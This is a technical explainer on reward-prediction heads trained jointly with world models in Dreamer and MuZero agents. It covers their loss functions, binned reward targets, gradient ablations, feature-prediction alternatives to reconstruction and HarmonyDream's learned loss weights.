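# Reward-prediction heads trained jointly with the world model in Dreamer- and MuZero-style agents

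## How the reward head is trained and used

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a video game frame or a robot's joint angles, and picks an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, a single number that scores the step. The agent aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 0.74. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it.

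Model-based agents learn a model of the environment that predicts where an action will lead, and use it to choose or practise actions, whereas many other agents learn what to do directly from the steps they have played. Dreamer and MuZero are the best-known families of model-based agents that work from images. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which learns its behaviour from sequences of states that its own model predicts. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which reached human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which ran with one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human data. *Mastering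 Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches a tree of possible moves, as its predecessor AlphaZero did, but uses a learned model instead of the rules of the game.

Agents in both families plan with latent states instead of raw observations. A frame of 64 by 64 grey pixels holds 4,096 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the next move, but a single frame does not show which way a ball is travelling. The latent state is a vector or a set of discrete codes that summarises what the agent has observed so far. The encoder network, which MuZero calls the representation function, turns observations into the latent state. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, so the agent can look ahead without producing images. A latent state that the dynamics model predicts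 without a real observation at that step is called an imagined state.

Imagined states come with no rewards from the environment, so the agent judges them with a reward head, a small network that predicts reward from the latent state or, in MuZero, from the latent state and an action. Both families train the head jointly with the encoder and the dynamics model on one summed loss, so an error in predicted reward changes how the agent forms its latent states as well as the head itself. The reward gradient is the part of the training signal that runs from the reward loss back into the encoder and dynamics model.

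### Dreamer's summed loss

In DreamerV3 the latent state has two parts, a recurrent vector h and a set of discrete codes z. At each time step a sequence model computes h from the previous h, the previous z and the last action. The encoder then combines h with the current observation x and outputs a probability distribution q over the codes. Together, h and a sample from q form the posterior state, so called because the agent computes it after seeing x. A separate network, the dynamics predictor, predicts the codes from h alone and outputs a distribution p. A sample from p gives the prior state, which the agent can compute before seeing x.

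Three heads read the posterior state. One reconstructs the observation, one predicts the reward r, and one predicts a flag c that is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it ends. The loss that Hafner and colleagues minimise for DreamerV3 is, at each time step,

loss = prediction + dynamics + 0.1 × representation,

prediction = − ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z),

dynamics = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ]),

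representation = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ]).

Each negative logarithm is large when the model gave low probability to what happened. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The stop-gradient, sg, passes a value forward but blocks the training signal from flowing back through it.

The observation term is the reconstruction loss. It trains the decoder, which reconstructs the observation from the latent state, and also the encoder and sequence model, which must keep enough detail in that state for the decoder to use. The reward term trains the reward head and, through the latent state, the same encoder and sequence model. It does not train the dynamics predictor, because the posterior state does not depend on that network's output. The episode-end term trains its own head and, again through the latent state,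 the encoder and sequence model. Without it, the agent would keep counting imagined rewards after the episode should have ended.

The two KL terms pull the prior and posterior state distributions towards each other, and stop-gradients determine which distribution each term trains. The dynamics term holds the posterior fixed and trains the prior to match it, which makes the model better at forecasting. The representation term holds the prior fixed and trains the posterior towards it, which makes the states easier to forecast. This second term has a weight of only 0.1 because the encoder could otherwise make its codes easy to forecast by removing information from them. For the same reason, both terms stop having any effect once the divergence falls below one nat (about 1.44 bits). DreamerV2 instead uses a single KL term, with 80 per cent of its weight on training the prior and 20 per cent on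 training the posterior.

The first Dreamer learns to reconstruct observations as well as predict rewards. Hafner and colleagues argued that, given a large and diverse dataset, a latent state that suffices to predict future rewards should in principle suffice for control. With limited data, and especially with sparse rewards, they expected a model to improve if it also learned about the observations that accompany rewards. In DreamerV2, the model predicts 4,096 pixels but only one reward per step, so the weight given to the reward loss matters.

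Published results labeled "DreamerV3" may not come from exactly this loss. According to PyTorch's documentation for its own implementation, the author-maintained code continues to change, and its named presets can differ from the protocol in the paper.

### What the head has to match

DreamerV2's reward head outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution with unit variance, so its log loss is half the squared error between predicted and true reward, plus a constant. This makes the gradient sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the head predicts 0, the gradient at its output has size 1 when the true reward is 1, and size 1,000 when the true reward is 1,000. Under joint training, this gradient also flows into the encoder, where a large one can outweigh the gradient from the reconstruction loss.

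To handle rewards of very different sizes, DreamerV3 first compresses them with the function symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which barely changes values near zero but shrinks large ones. For example, 1 becomes 0.69, 100 becomes 4.62, and 10,000 becomes 9.21. Unlike a plain logarithm, symlog also works for zero and negative rewards. Its inverse is called symexp.

The other move turns regression into classification. The head outputs probabilities over a row of bins whose positions run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or roughly from minus to plus 485 million, packed densely around zero and sparsely far out. The training target for a given reward puts weight on the two bins nearest to it and zero on the rest, in proportions that average back to the reward; the method is called two-hot encoding. Suppose, for illustration, that neighbouring bins stand at 0 and 1.718. A reward of 1 then gets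 weight 0.418 on the lower bin and 0.582 on the upper one, since 0.582 × 1.718 = 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between target and predicted probabilities, and the predicted reward is the average of the bin positions under the predicted probabilities. (One early sentence of the paper assigns the reward head a squared loss on symlog targets. The later, detailed account gives it the binned loss.)

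The gradient at each of the head's outputs is therefore the difference between two probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1, whether the reward is 1 or a million, and large rewards no longer cause gradient spikes in the encoder. The head can also represent uncertainty about the reward. If a state yields 0 half of the time and 100 the other half, a head trained by squared error on symlog targets learns to predict the average of 0 and 4.62 (the symlog of 100), which symexp turns back into a reward of about 9. The binned head puts half of its probability near 0 and half near 100, so its average is 50, the true mean.

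MuZero had already used bins for Atari. Its reward head predicts a distribution over 601 bins, one for each whole number from −300 to 300, after a square-root-like scaling of the reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues found cross-entropy more stable than squared error for rewards and values of variable scale. However, MuZero averages over the bins before it undoes the scaling, so its formulas would give about 30 for the half-and-half state above.

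In DreamerV3's ablations on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues ranked the binned classification loss third among their robustness techniques, behind the KL objective and return normalisation. In *Simulus*, Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined several known improvements in a world-model agent, then removed them one at a time on eight Atari games and eight continuous-control tasks. The agent's reward head has 128 bins on the symlog scale and uses a target that spreads the weight over neighbouring bins in a bell curve. Earlier work on value functions had found such targets better than two-hot ones. Classification contributed to the final scores and appeared to make the agent's exploration bonus more effective. This bonus, given for states in which the model's predictions of the next observation disagree, mattered more than classification did.

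The result supports binned targets as a practical choice, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the reward head, because Cohen and colleagues switched off classification for reward and value prediction together. The DreamerV3 ablation has the same limitation. Cohen and colleagues also used Atari games on which performance varied a good deal. In addition, Simulus trains the network that turns images into discrete tokens separately from its other components, so the reward loss shapes the sequence model but cannot reach the image encoder. A gain in Simulus's score is therefore little evidence of how a reward gradient affects an encoder.

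### Following the reward gradient back

A small calculation shows how the reward gradient affects an encoder. Suppose the latent state is (0.1, 0.5) and the reward head is linear with weights (2, 0). The predicted reward is 2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.2. The true reward is 1, so the error is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The loss is half the squared error, as in DreamerV2.

The gradient of this loss for the latent state is the error times the head's weights, −0.8 × (2, 0) = (−1.6, 0). The gradient for the head's weights is the error times the latent state, −0.8 × (0.1, 0.5) = (−0.08, −0.4). Training moves each quantity against its gradient, so the first latent coordinate rises and the second stays the same. The reward loss changes only the latent coordinates that already have nonzero weight in the head. Both of the head's weights increase, but the second, which was zero, increases more because the second latent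 coordinate is larger in this state.

A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the latent state to (0.26, 0.5) and the weights to (2.008, 0.04), which raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.54. Nearly all of the gain comes from the latent state. Changing only the weights would have raised the prediction to 0.22. On the next step, the latent state's second coordinate also changes because its weight is no longer zero, but it moves only about a fiftieth as far as the first.

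In a real agent, the latent state is the encoder's output, so training can't change it directly. The gradient (−1.6, 0) instead backpropagates into the encoder's weights, which change so that this observation and similar ones produce a larger first coordinate. A stop-gradient between the latent state and the head would replace (−1.6, 0) with (0, 0) without changing the head's own gradient. The head would still learn to predict reward, but only from information that the other losses had trained the latent state to contain.

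Suppose that the second coordinate in the same example were 0 instead of 0.5, with its weight still at 0. Then neither the coordinate nor the weight would receive any gradient from this example, however useful the missing feature might be for predicting reward. The reward gradient strengthens a feature only if the head already gives it weight, and the head learns to use a feature only if the latent state already contains it, so the reward loss can't introduce a feature that is missing from both. Reconstruction can, because the decoder needs the feature to reproduce the observation, whether or not it is related to reward.

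Real reward heads have several layers, so no single list of weights shows which parts of the latent state affect the prediction. The rule still holds locally. The gradient for the latent state is the error times the slope of the head at that state, so a direction in which the head is flat receives no gradient. DreamerV3 begins training with the head entirely flat. Hafner and colleagues set its output weights to zero because random ones could produce large predicted rewards early on and delay learning. As a result, the first reward gradient to reach the encoder is exactly zero, and the reward loss can't change the latent state until the head has changed.

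### Where Dreamer and MuZero part ways

Dreamer trains its reward head to predict recorded rewards from posterior states, which the encoder computes using the observation recorded at each step. To train its policy, the agent starts from one of these states and rolls the dynamics model forward, for 15 steps in DreamerV2. The head predicts a reward for each later state, but these are prior states, computed without observations, and the reward loss is never applied to them.

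The KL term justifies using the reward head on imagined states. If prior states resemble posterior states, a head trained on posterior states should also work on prior ones. This guarantee is indirect, because the KL term penalizes a mismatch between codes in the same way whether or not it affects reward. In DreamerV3, the term also provides no gradient below one nat. It compares the two distributions only one step ahead, when the prediction is based on a sequence of real observations, whereas the prediction at the tenth step of imagination depends on nine earlier predictions.

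MuZero closes this gap by training the reward head on the same kind of states that it meets in planning. During training, it encodes the observations at the start of a recorded stretch of play, then unrolls the dynamics model by applying it repeatedly along the next five recorded actions. The head predicts a reward at each step, and the loss compares that prediction with the reward the agent received. The gradient from the fifth step passes back through all five applications of the dynamics model to the encoder, so the reward loss also trains the dynamics model. In Dreamer, the reward gradient reaches the sequence model but not the dynamics predictor. MuZero's advantage is limited, though, because the unrolled states follow actions that the agent took, while its search also tries actions that it did not take.

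The families also differ in what else shapes the latent state. Dreamer has an actor, the network that chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. In both the first Dreamer and DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues hold the world model fixed while these two learn, so their gradients do not affect its representations. Apart from the signal for the end of an episode, the task therefore influences what the encoder keeps only through reward prediction. This holds less strictly for DreamerV3, because its critic also trains on replayed experience, and the paper's ablation section describes reward and value gradients together as signals that shape the representations.

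Schrittwieser and colleagues train all parts of MuZero together on the sum of a reward loss, a value loss and a policy loss at every unrolled step, without any reconstruction. The value target is a sum of observed rewards plus an estimate of what comes after them, so reward shapes the latent state through both the reward head and the value. This overlap makes it much harder to isolate what the encoder has learned from the reward head than in the first two Dreamers. In chess, Go and shogi, where nothing is scored until the end, MuZero drops the reward loss, and the outcome of the game enters training only through the value.

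### Where the predicted rewards go

In Dreamer the predicted rewards form the training signal for behaviour. From each starting state the actor and the dynamics model produce an imagined sequence, and the head assigns it rewards. DreamerV2 combines these into a target called the λ-return, working backwards from the last state:

V(t) = r(t) + γ(t) · [ (1 − λ) · v(t+1) + λ · V(t+1) ].

Here r is the reward head's output, v is the critic's value estimate, λ is 0.95, and γ is the predicted discount, which falls towards zero where the model predicts the episode will end. The critic learns to match V, and the actor learns to increase it. DreamerV3 uses the same kind of target.

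Suppose the head wrongly predicts a reward of 1 in the tenth state after the start, where the environment would give 0. With a discount of 0.999 and a λ of 0.95, this error directly raises the return estimate at the start by (0.999 × 0.95)^10, or about 0.59. The critic trains on the same inflated targets, so if the actor's imagined path keeps leading through that state, the excess approaches 0.99, the full discounted value of the false reward. Actions that lead towards the state will look better than they are, and the actor will choose them more often.

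The actor can learn from the reward head's gradient as well as from its predictions. For continuous control, the first two Dreamers pass the gradient of the return back through the predicted rewards and the dynamics model into the actor. This pushes the actor toward actions that increase the predicted reward, even if the gradient is an artifact of how the head was fitted. DreamerV3 samples actions and reinforces those whose returns exceed the critic's estimate, which requires the predicted rewards but not their gradients. Hafner and colleagues also train its critic on real rewards, using a second loss on replayed sequences with a weight of 0.3, to help in environments where rewards are hard to predict.

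MuZero uses predicted rewards when it chooses a move. Each simulation in its tree search follows a path of actions from the current state to a new node, for which the dynamics model predicts a latent state and a reward. The search then adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value estimate at the end. For a path of two actions with predicted rewards 0 and 1, a final value of 2 and a discount of 0.997, the total is 0 + 0.997 + 0.994 × 2 = 2.985. The search keeps a running average of these totals for each action in the tree, and later simulations favour actions with high averages. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in the board games, the agent picks its move based on how often the search visited each action.

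A false reward in MuZero's search tree attracts visits, and because the visit counts are also the training target for the policy, the error can outlast the search that produced it. MuZero's value targets are less exposed to such errors than DreamerV2's because they start with rewards the agent actually received (ten steps of them in Atari) and only then use an estimate from the search. In both families, ordinary play can correct the error. The agent tries to collect the false reward, receives nothing, and stores the experience, and later training lowers the prediction. This works only if the agent can reach the situation in question and that situation produces a latent state close to the one where the head was wrong.

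The reward loss trains the encoder alongside the reconstruction loss in Dreamer and the value and policy losses in MuZero. The equations do not show what reward learning makes the latent state encode, or what the head predicts for states where it had no recorded reward to train on.

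## DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 with reward gradients switched off

To test what the reward gradient adds to the latent state, Hafner and colleagues blocked it in DreamerV2 and measured how well the agent still played 55 Atari games. They put a stop-gradient between the latent state and the reward head, so the head kept learning but its errors no longer changed the encoder or the sequence model. In a separate experiment, they put the stop-gradient in front of the decoder instead.

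### What happened to the scores

Without reward gradients, scores rose on 15 games, fell on 22 and tied on 18, where a tie means the two scores were within 5 per cent of each other. Without image gradients, scores rose on 3 games, fell on 51 and tied on 1.

The split of 15 to 22 could easily be due to chance. If each of those 37 games were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three, whereas a split of 3 to 51 would almost never occur. Other changes Hafner and colleagues made in the same study also had much clearer effects. Replacing the discrete codes with Gaussian variables lowered scores on 42 games, and removing the 80/20 weighting in the KL term lowered them on 44.

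The summary scores agree with these counts. A gamer-normalised score puts random play at 0 and a professional human player at 1, while a record-normalised score puts the human world record at 1. The clipped record mean caps each game's record-normalised score at 1 before averaging, so a few very high scores can't dominate it.

| Measure over 55 games | Full agent | No reward gradients | No image gradients |
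|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer median | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.05 |
| Gamer mean | 13.39 | 14.29 | 0.37 |
| Record mean | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Clipped record mean | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Another version of the paper reports different gamer means, 11.33 for the full agent and 6.18 without reward gradients. The 11.33 is probably a mistake, because the same version gives it as the gamer mean of the final agent in its main results, and the ablation used a slightly earlier agent. If it were correct, removing reward gradients would cut the gamer mean almost in half while barely changing the other three measures.

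The gamer mean is also unusually sensitive to single games, because each game's score is divided by the gap between the human and random scores, which is tiny in some games. For James Bond, one of the paper's score tables lists 7 points for random play, 29 for the human and 9,269 for DreamerV2. The normalised score is (9,269 − 7) / (29 − 7) = 421, so this game adds 421 / 55, or about 7.7, to the mean. The DreamerV3 paper uses a random score of 29 and a human score of 303 for the same game. With those reference scores, 9,269 points give a normalised score of 34 and add only 0.6 to the mean.

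A switch between these two sets of reference scores would explain most of the difference between 14.29 and 6.18. It would also lower the full agent's 13.39 to about 6.3, so the gamer mean would hardly have changed either. The median is much safer here because it doesn't depend on how far the best game's score is above the others.

### Why blocking the reward gradient cost so little

The similar results suggest that in most games a latent state trained to reproduce the image already contained enough information for the reward head to predict rewards. This is plausible for Atari, where points usually follow a visible event, such as an enemy disappearing from the screen.

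With reward gradients switched off, DreamerV2's representations still learned from the episode-end gradient as well as from images. In many games an episode ends when the player runs out of lives, so predicting the end carries information about the task. Hafner and colleagues' claim that DreamerV2 learns general representations "from image information alone" is therefore a little too strong.

The reward gradient may also have mattered little because it was small. On Atari, DreamerV2 applies tanh to rewards, which squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1. If the reward head predicts 0, its loss (half the squared error) is therefore less than 0.5, however large the original reward was. The image loss sums half the squared error over all 4,096 pixels, so an error of only 1/64 at every pixel brings it to ½ × 4,096 × (1/64)² = 0.5.

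A missed reward therefore adds no more to the loss than a faint shading error across the screen. Stopping such a weak reward gradient can't show how a stronger one would have affected the latent state, so researchers have also tried reweighting the reward loss, as in HarmonyDream.

The collapse without image gradients has a similar explanation. Only the reward loss, the episode-end loss and the KL term then shape the latent state, and the KL term pushes it towards carrying little information. Reconstruction normally counteracts this by training the latent state to predict every pixel of every frame. Without reconstruction, the only other targets are one reward and one episode flag per step, and in most steps neither changes.

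Hafner and colleagues had run into the same problem with the first Dreamer. On continuous-control tasks, they compared a version trained with reconstruction to one trained only to predict rewards, which was not enough to learn the tasks.

These failures apply to reward prediction within Dreamer. MuZero works without reconstruction, but its encoder also learns from the value and policy losses, whereas DreamerV2's encoder gets no gradient from the critic or actor.

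### Would a latent state not fitted to past rewards generalise better?

Hafner and colleagues suggest that performance improved in the 15 games because a latent state not shaped by past rewards may work better in new situations.

A plausible explanation for this is that, early in training, the reward gradient strengthens features that predict rewards only from the parts of the game the agent can already reach. These features take up room in a latent state of limited size. In DreamerV2, the discrete part of that state consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Suppose the agent first earns points by shooting and only much later by opening doors. Reconstruction would keep a visible door in the latent state even before the agent had earned any reward from it, while a strong reward gradient might favour the details of the shooting.

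The ablation gives this idea only weak support. The idea explains the games that improved but not the 22 that got worse, and random variation between runs could explain many of the changes in both directions. Hafner and colleagues ran only two seeds for the companion ablations on discrete codes and the KL term. With so few runs, a difference of slightly more than 5 per cent on one game means little. They also describe the differences as small, and at the end of the paper they conclude more simply that performance does not depend on whether the representations are trained to predict rewards.

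The experiment also did not measure generalisation directly. Hafner and colleagues trained each agent on one game and scored it on the same game. An agent reaches new screens as it improves, so better generalisation could raise its score, but so could faster learning, better exploration or more accurate predictions of familiar scenes.

One could test this suggestion directly by training agents with and without reward gradients on some levels of a game and scoring them on held-out levels. To separate the quality of the latent state from everything else that affects the score, one could then freeze both encoders and train a new head on each to predict a new reward. If the suggestion is right, the head should learn the new reward more easily from the encoder that never received reward gradients.

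### A ball of one pixel

DreamerV2 scored 41,860 on Video Pinball, while Rainbow and IQN, two agents that learn without a world model, scored 466,895 and 415,833. It was the only game on which Hafner and colleagues found DreamerV2 clearly behind these agents. The ball, the most important object in the game, occupies a single pixel, and they suspect that the reconstruction loss therefore did too little to train the encoder to represent it.

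Suppose the ball differs in brightness from its background by 1 on the model's scale. If the decoder leaves it out, the loss rises by 0.5, the same amount as for an error of 1/64 at every pixel. Improving the shading of the table can therefore reduce the loss as much as drawing the ball, although the two errors have very different consequences for the player.

The DreamerV2 agent that scored 41,860 had its reward gradient switched on, so the gradient apparently did not compensate, even though the ball's position determines when points arrive. The gradient may have been too weak, for the reasons given above. If the encoder does not represent the ball at all, the gradient also has no feature to strengthen.

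The usual comparison with human scores makes this failure hard to see, because the human player scored only 1,411 points more than random play on Video Pinball (17,668 versus 16,257). DreamerV2's 41,860 therefore counts as about 18 times the human level, even though it is less than a tenth of Rainbow's score.

DreamerV3, which still reconstructs images, later scored 940,631 on the same game, ahead of MuZero's 775,304. An agent that reconstructs images can therefore score well on a game with a tiny object. The score alone is not enough to tell which change helped, because DreamerV3 differs from DreamerV2 in many ways, including model size (200 million parameters, up from 22 million).

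One possible explanation is how DreamerV3 treats the KL term. Hafner and colleagues note that in games where individual pixels matter, the pressure towards predictable codes must be weak for the latent state to keep fine details. DreamerV3 keeps this pressure weak with a low weight and a one-nat cut-off, so a ball that adds little to the reconstruction loss is more likely to stay in the code.

### The same test on DreamerV3

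Hafner and colleagues ran a similar ablation with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, stopping either the reconstruction gradients or both the reward and value gradients. Performance again depended mainly on reconstruction, though the reward and value gradients improved it further on some tasks. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores like the one for DreamerV2.

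The gain on some tasks can't be credited to the reward head, because the value gradient was removed at the same time. The two gradients favour different features. Suppose an agent picks up a key and receives a reward 50 steps later, when it opens a door. At the moment of the pickup, the correct reward prediction is 0, which requires no information about the key. But the value should rise as soon as the agent has the key, so a value gradient can train the encoder to represent the key from that moment. Hafner and colleagues would have had to stop only the reward gradient to measure its contribution in DreamerV3.

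The comparison with DreamerV2 is also loose for other reasons. DreamerV3 replaced the squared error on rewards with the binned classification loss, which changes how strongly a reward error affects the encoder, and its ablation used 14 tasks rather than the 55 Atari games used for DreamerV2. Despite these differences, both agents' performance drops far more when reconstruction stops shaping the latent state than when reward prediction does.

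Hafner and colleagues suggest that later versions of Dreamer could pretrain on data without rewards. For example, a model could learn what objects look like and how they move from a large collection of videos. The agent would then need recorded rewards mainly to train the reward head. But the head would have to work with whatever the pretraining had kept, and as in Video Pinball, that may not include the object that matters most.

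### Predicting features instead of pixels

The ablations compare training with and without reconstruction, so they don't show whether the latent state needs to predict pixels or just some rich target. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with continuous deterministic representation prediction (CDP), which trains the model to predict its own features of the next observation.

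A feature extractor first turns the current observation x into a vector u of continuous numbers, and the encoder reads u in place of x. Once the sequence model has computed the next recurrent vector h, a small predictor network uses it to estimate the next u, before the agent has seen the next observation. Hauri and Zenke call the estimate û and add the loss

CDP = − cos( sg(u), û ).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If u is (3, 4), an estimate of (6, 8) gets the best possible loss, −1, because only direction matters, while an estimate of (4, −3) gets 0. The loss doesn't compare pixels, so the area an object covers on the screen doesn't determine how much the object counts in the loss.

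A model trained to predict its own features can collapse. If the extractor produced the same vector for every observation, the prediction would be perfect and the features useless. The stop-gradient on u prevents the loss from moving the target directly towards the estimate. The extractor can still learn from the loss through earlier observations, which affect h and therefore û. Hauri and Zenke also train the sequence model's predictors at a higher learning rate, so that they keep up with the slowly changing features. They base this on theoretical work on when self-prediction remains stable.

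DreamerV3's KL term already trains the model to predict its own discrete codes, so Hauri and Zenke had to show that the new target adds something. They used Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which an agent must gather resources, make tools and survive, and gave each agent one million steps. The Crafter score gives most credit for unlocking new achievements. Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0 to 1 per cent increases the score more than raising another from 90 to 100 per cent.

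| Training of the latent state | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with reconstruction | 14.5 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP, with feature prediction | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Neither reconstruction nor feature prediction | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| Dreamer-CDP with reward gradients stopped | 12.7 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL terms | 6.3 ± 1.9 |

The score of 3.2 is consistent with the DreamerV2 result without image gradients. In both cases, rewards, episode ends and the KL terms were not enough to learn a good latent state. Feature prediction recovered the lost performance, so reconstructing pixels is not essential on Crafter. It still needed the KL terms, which train the dynamics predictor used in imagination. Without them, the score fell to 6.3.

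Hauri and Zenke claim only that Dreamer-CDP matches DreamerV3, which is a fair reading of Crafter scores of 16.2 for Dreamer-CDP and 14.5 for DreamerV3. The gap is smaller than the spread between runs of Dreamer-CDP, and they took the DreamerV3 score from published results instead of retraining the agent. DreamerV3 had the higher total reward, at 11.7 against 9.8 for Dreamer-CDP. The Crafter score favours a wide range of achievements, so an agent can do well on it while collecting less reward.

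Earlier attempts to drop reconstruction did worse on Crafter. MuDreamer, which trains the world model to predict values and the agent's actions, scored 7.3. DreamerPro, which learns by assigning observations and altered views of them to clusters, scored 4.7 in a published test. But MuDreamer had performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and a set of continuous-control tasks, and better when the control tasks had natural video-like backgrounds. Hauri and Zenke think actions carry too little information in Crafter for MuDreamer's method to work well. A substitute for reconstruction can therefore succeed on one benchmark and fail on another, and Hauri and Zenke's own evidence comes only from Crafter.

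Stopping the reward gradient affected Dreamer-CDP more than DreamerV2. Dreamer-CDP's score fell from 16.2 to 12.7, about a fifth, whereas DreamerV2's summary scores hardly changed. This may be because DreamerV2 reconstructs pixels, which are a fixed target outside the model, while Dreamer-CDP has to predict only the features that its own extractor produces. If the extractor ignores an object, the feature loss doesn't penalise the omission, so Dreamer-CDP may depend more on recorded rewards to learn to represent useful objects.

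Crafter could also be the reason, since its rewards mark specific achievements that the agent must learn to tell apart. Stopping the reward gradient in an ordinary DreamerV3 on Crafter would separate the two explanations, but Hauri and Zenke don't report that experiment.

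## HarmonyDream and the weight of the reward loss

Stopping the reward gradient shows how an agent performs when a weak signal is removed. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead strengthened the signal by multiplying DreamerV2's reward loss by 10 or 100, and the agent learned several robot tasks in far fewer steps.

They started from DreamerV2's summed loss, with a separate weight for the image, reward and KL terms:

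loss = w_o · L_o + w_r · L_r + w_d · L_d.

By default all three weights are about 1, but the losses still differ in influence. As on Atari, the model predicts a single reward but a whole image, here one of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values. Ma and colleagues measured a reward loss about two orders of magnitude smaller than the image loss.

If the decoder gets every colour value wrong by one brightness level out of 256, an imperceptible error, the image loss rises by ½ × 12,288 × (1/255)², or about 0.094. A reward prediction has to be wrong by 0.43 to raise the loss by the same amount, or by only 0.043 if the reward loss has a weight of 100.

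DreamerV3's binned reward loss is larger than DreamerV2's squared error, but it doesn't remove the imbalance between the reward and image losses. On RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with detailed images, Ma and colleagues found that the binned reward loss was still two orders of magnitude smaller than the image loss.

### Three weights and a lever

The first experiments used three tasks from Meta-world, another robot-arm benchmark: pulling up a lever, pulling up a handle from the side, and hammering. Ma and colleagues trained DreamerV2 with reward weights of 1, 10 and 100. The larger weights sped up learning considerably, but the best value depended on the task. A weight of 100 worked best for the lever, while 10 worked better for the handle. When they removed the image loss, the agent did worse and its results varied widely between runs.

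These scores alone can't show that the latent state improved. An agent that learns faster also collects better data, which would improve its model even if the reward weight had no direct effect on the representation. Ma and colleagues therefore trained agents with different reward weights on one fixed dataset. The dataset contained 250,000 steps from a separate DreamerV2 agent's whole training run on Lever Pull, including early failures and later successes.

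HarmonyDream then compared the models on an attempt in which the robot had failed to lift the lever. Each model received 15 frames and predicted the next 35 from the robot's actions alone. The model with a reward weight of 1 predicted that the lever would rise with the arm, and predicted rewards for a lift that had not happened. The model with a weight of 100 predicted both the lever and the rewards correctly.

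A likely reason is that the arm and lever move together in every successful attempt. A model that always shows them moving together is often right, and when it is wrong, only the lever's few pixels are misplaced. But the reward depends on the lever, so a heavier reward loss penalizes this mistake more and forces the encoder and dynamics model to separate the two movements. In the default model, the actor would earn imagined rewards for raising an empty gripper.

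Ma and colleagues chose this attempt because the default agent had failed in it, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common the error is. In a second test, they gathered 10,000 segments of 50 steps from agents with the default weight and 10,000 from agents with a larger one, and trained a small network to predict the true positions of the task's objects from the latent state. On held-out segments, the errors were lower for latent states from the models with the larger weight. This supports the claim that the encoder had learned more about those objects. The test didn't measure whether the encoder had lost other information, because the network had to predict only positions that mattered to the task.

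Experiments on the fixed dataset also showed that reconstruction helps the reward head. Two models, both with a reward weight of 100, received 35 frames and predicted the rewards of the next 15 steps. The mean squared error was 0.379 with the image loss and 0.416 without it. The image loss evidently led the latent state to encode information that it did not encode when trained on the reward loss alone.

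### Letting the losses set their own weights

Trying several weights for every task is expensive, so Ma and colleagues made the weights trainable. HarmonyDream gives each of the three losses its own positive number s and replaces the loss L with

L / s + ln(1 + s).

The first term makes 1/s the weight of the loss. It would shrink towards zero if s could grow freely, but the logarithm penalises a large s. To find the best s for a given average loss, set the derivative with respect to s to zero:

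−L / s² + 1 / (1 + s) = 0, so s² = L · (1 + s).

The positive solution of this quadratic equation is

s = (L + √(L² + 4L)) / 2.

For L = 0.01, s is about 0.105 and the weight is about 9.5. For L = 100, s is about 101 and the weight is about 0.0099. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the solution would be s = L, and the weights would be 100 and 0.01.

| Average loss L | Weight without the 1 | Weight in HarmonyDream | Weighted loss in HarmonyDream |
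|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The simpler formula would bring every loss to exactly 1, while HarmonyDream only brings the losses closer together. For example, an image loss of 100 and a reward loss of 0.01 start at a ratio of 10,000 to 1 and end at about 10 to 1. A reward loss can become very small, and without HarmonyDream's correction its weight would then become extremely large. When Ma and colleagues left the correction out on a task with a four-legged robot, the reward weight grew so large that the KL term diverged and performance fell.

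In practice the agent learns s by gradient descent with the rest of the model, so the weight follows the typical size of the loss instead of jumping with every batch. The learned reward weight was higher for the lever than for the handle, consistent with the best manual settings.

An older method, uncertainty weighting, also learns its weights, but it treats each pixel as a separate prediction. For the image loss, the penalty on s therefore becomes 12,288 · ln(s), and the best s is L / 12,288. The weighted image loss is then always 12,288, against 1 for the reward, so the imbalance returns. HarmonyDream avoids this by counting the whole image as one task. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses HarmonyDream's formula to balance 26 Atari games in one agent, with one s per game, which leaves the ratio between image and reward loss within each game unchanged.

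The size of a loss is only a rough guide to its effect on the encoder. If a reward of 1 arrives once in 500 steps and the head always predicts 0, its average loss is ½ / 500 = 0.001. HarmonyDream would then settle on a weight of about 31, the same as for a head that predicts frequent rewards very accurately. Ma and colleagues suggest looking for better measures than loss size.

### How much the agents gained

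Ma and colleagues report overall gains of 10 to 69 percentage points over the unmodified agent on visual robot tasks. Gains were larger on some individual tasks. DreamerV2 learned no useful behaviour in a million steps on Meta-world's Push and Assembly tasks, while HarmonyDream's success rate exceeded 75 per cent on Push and 90 per cent on Assembly. On RLBench, HarmonyDream gained 28 points at pushing a button and 50 at reaching a target. It also beat the best manual weight on most of the tasks compared.

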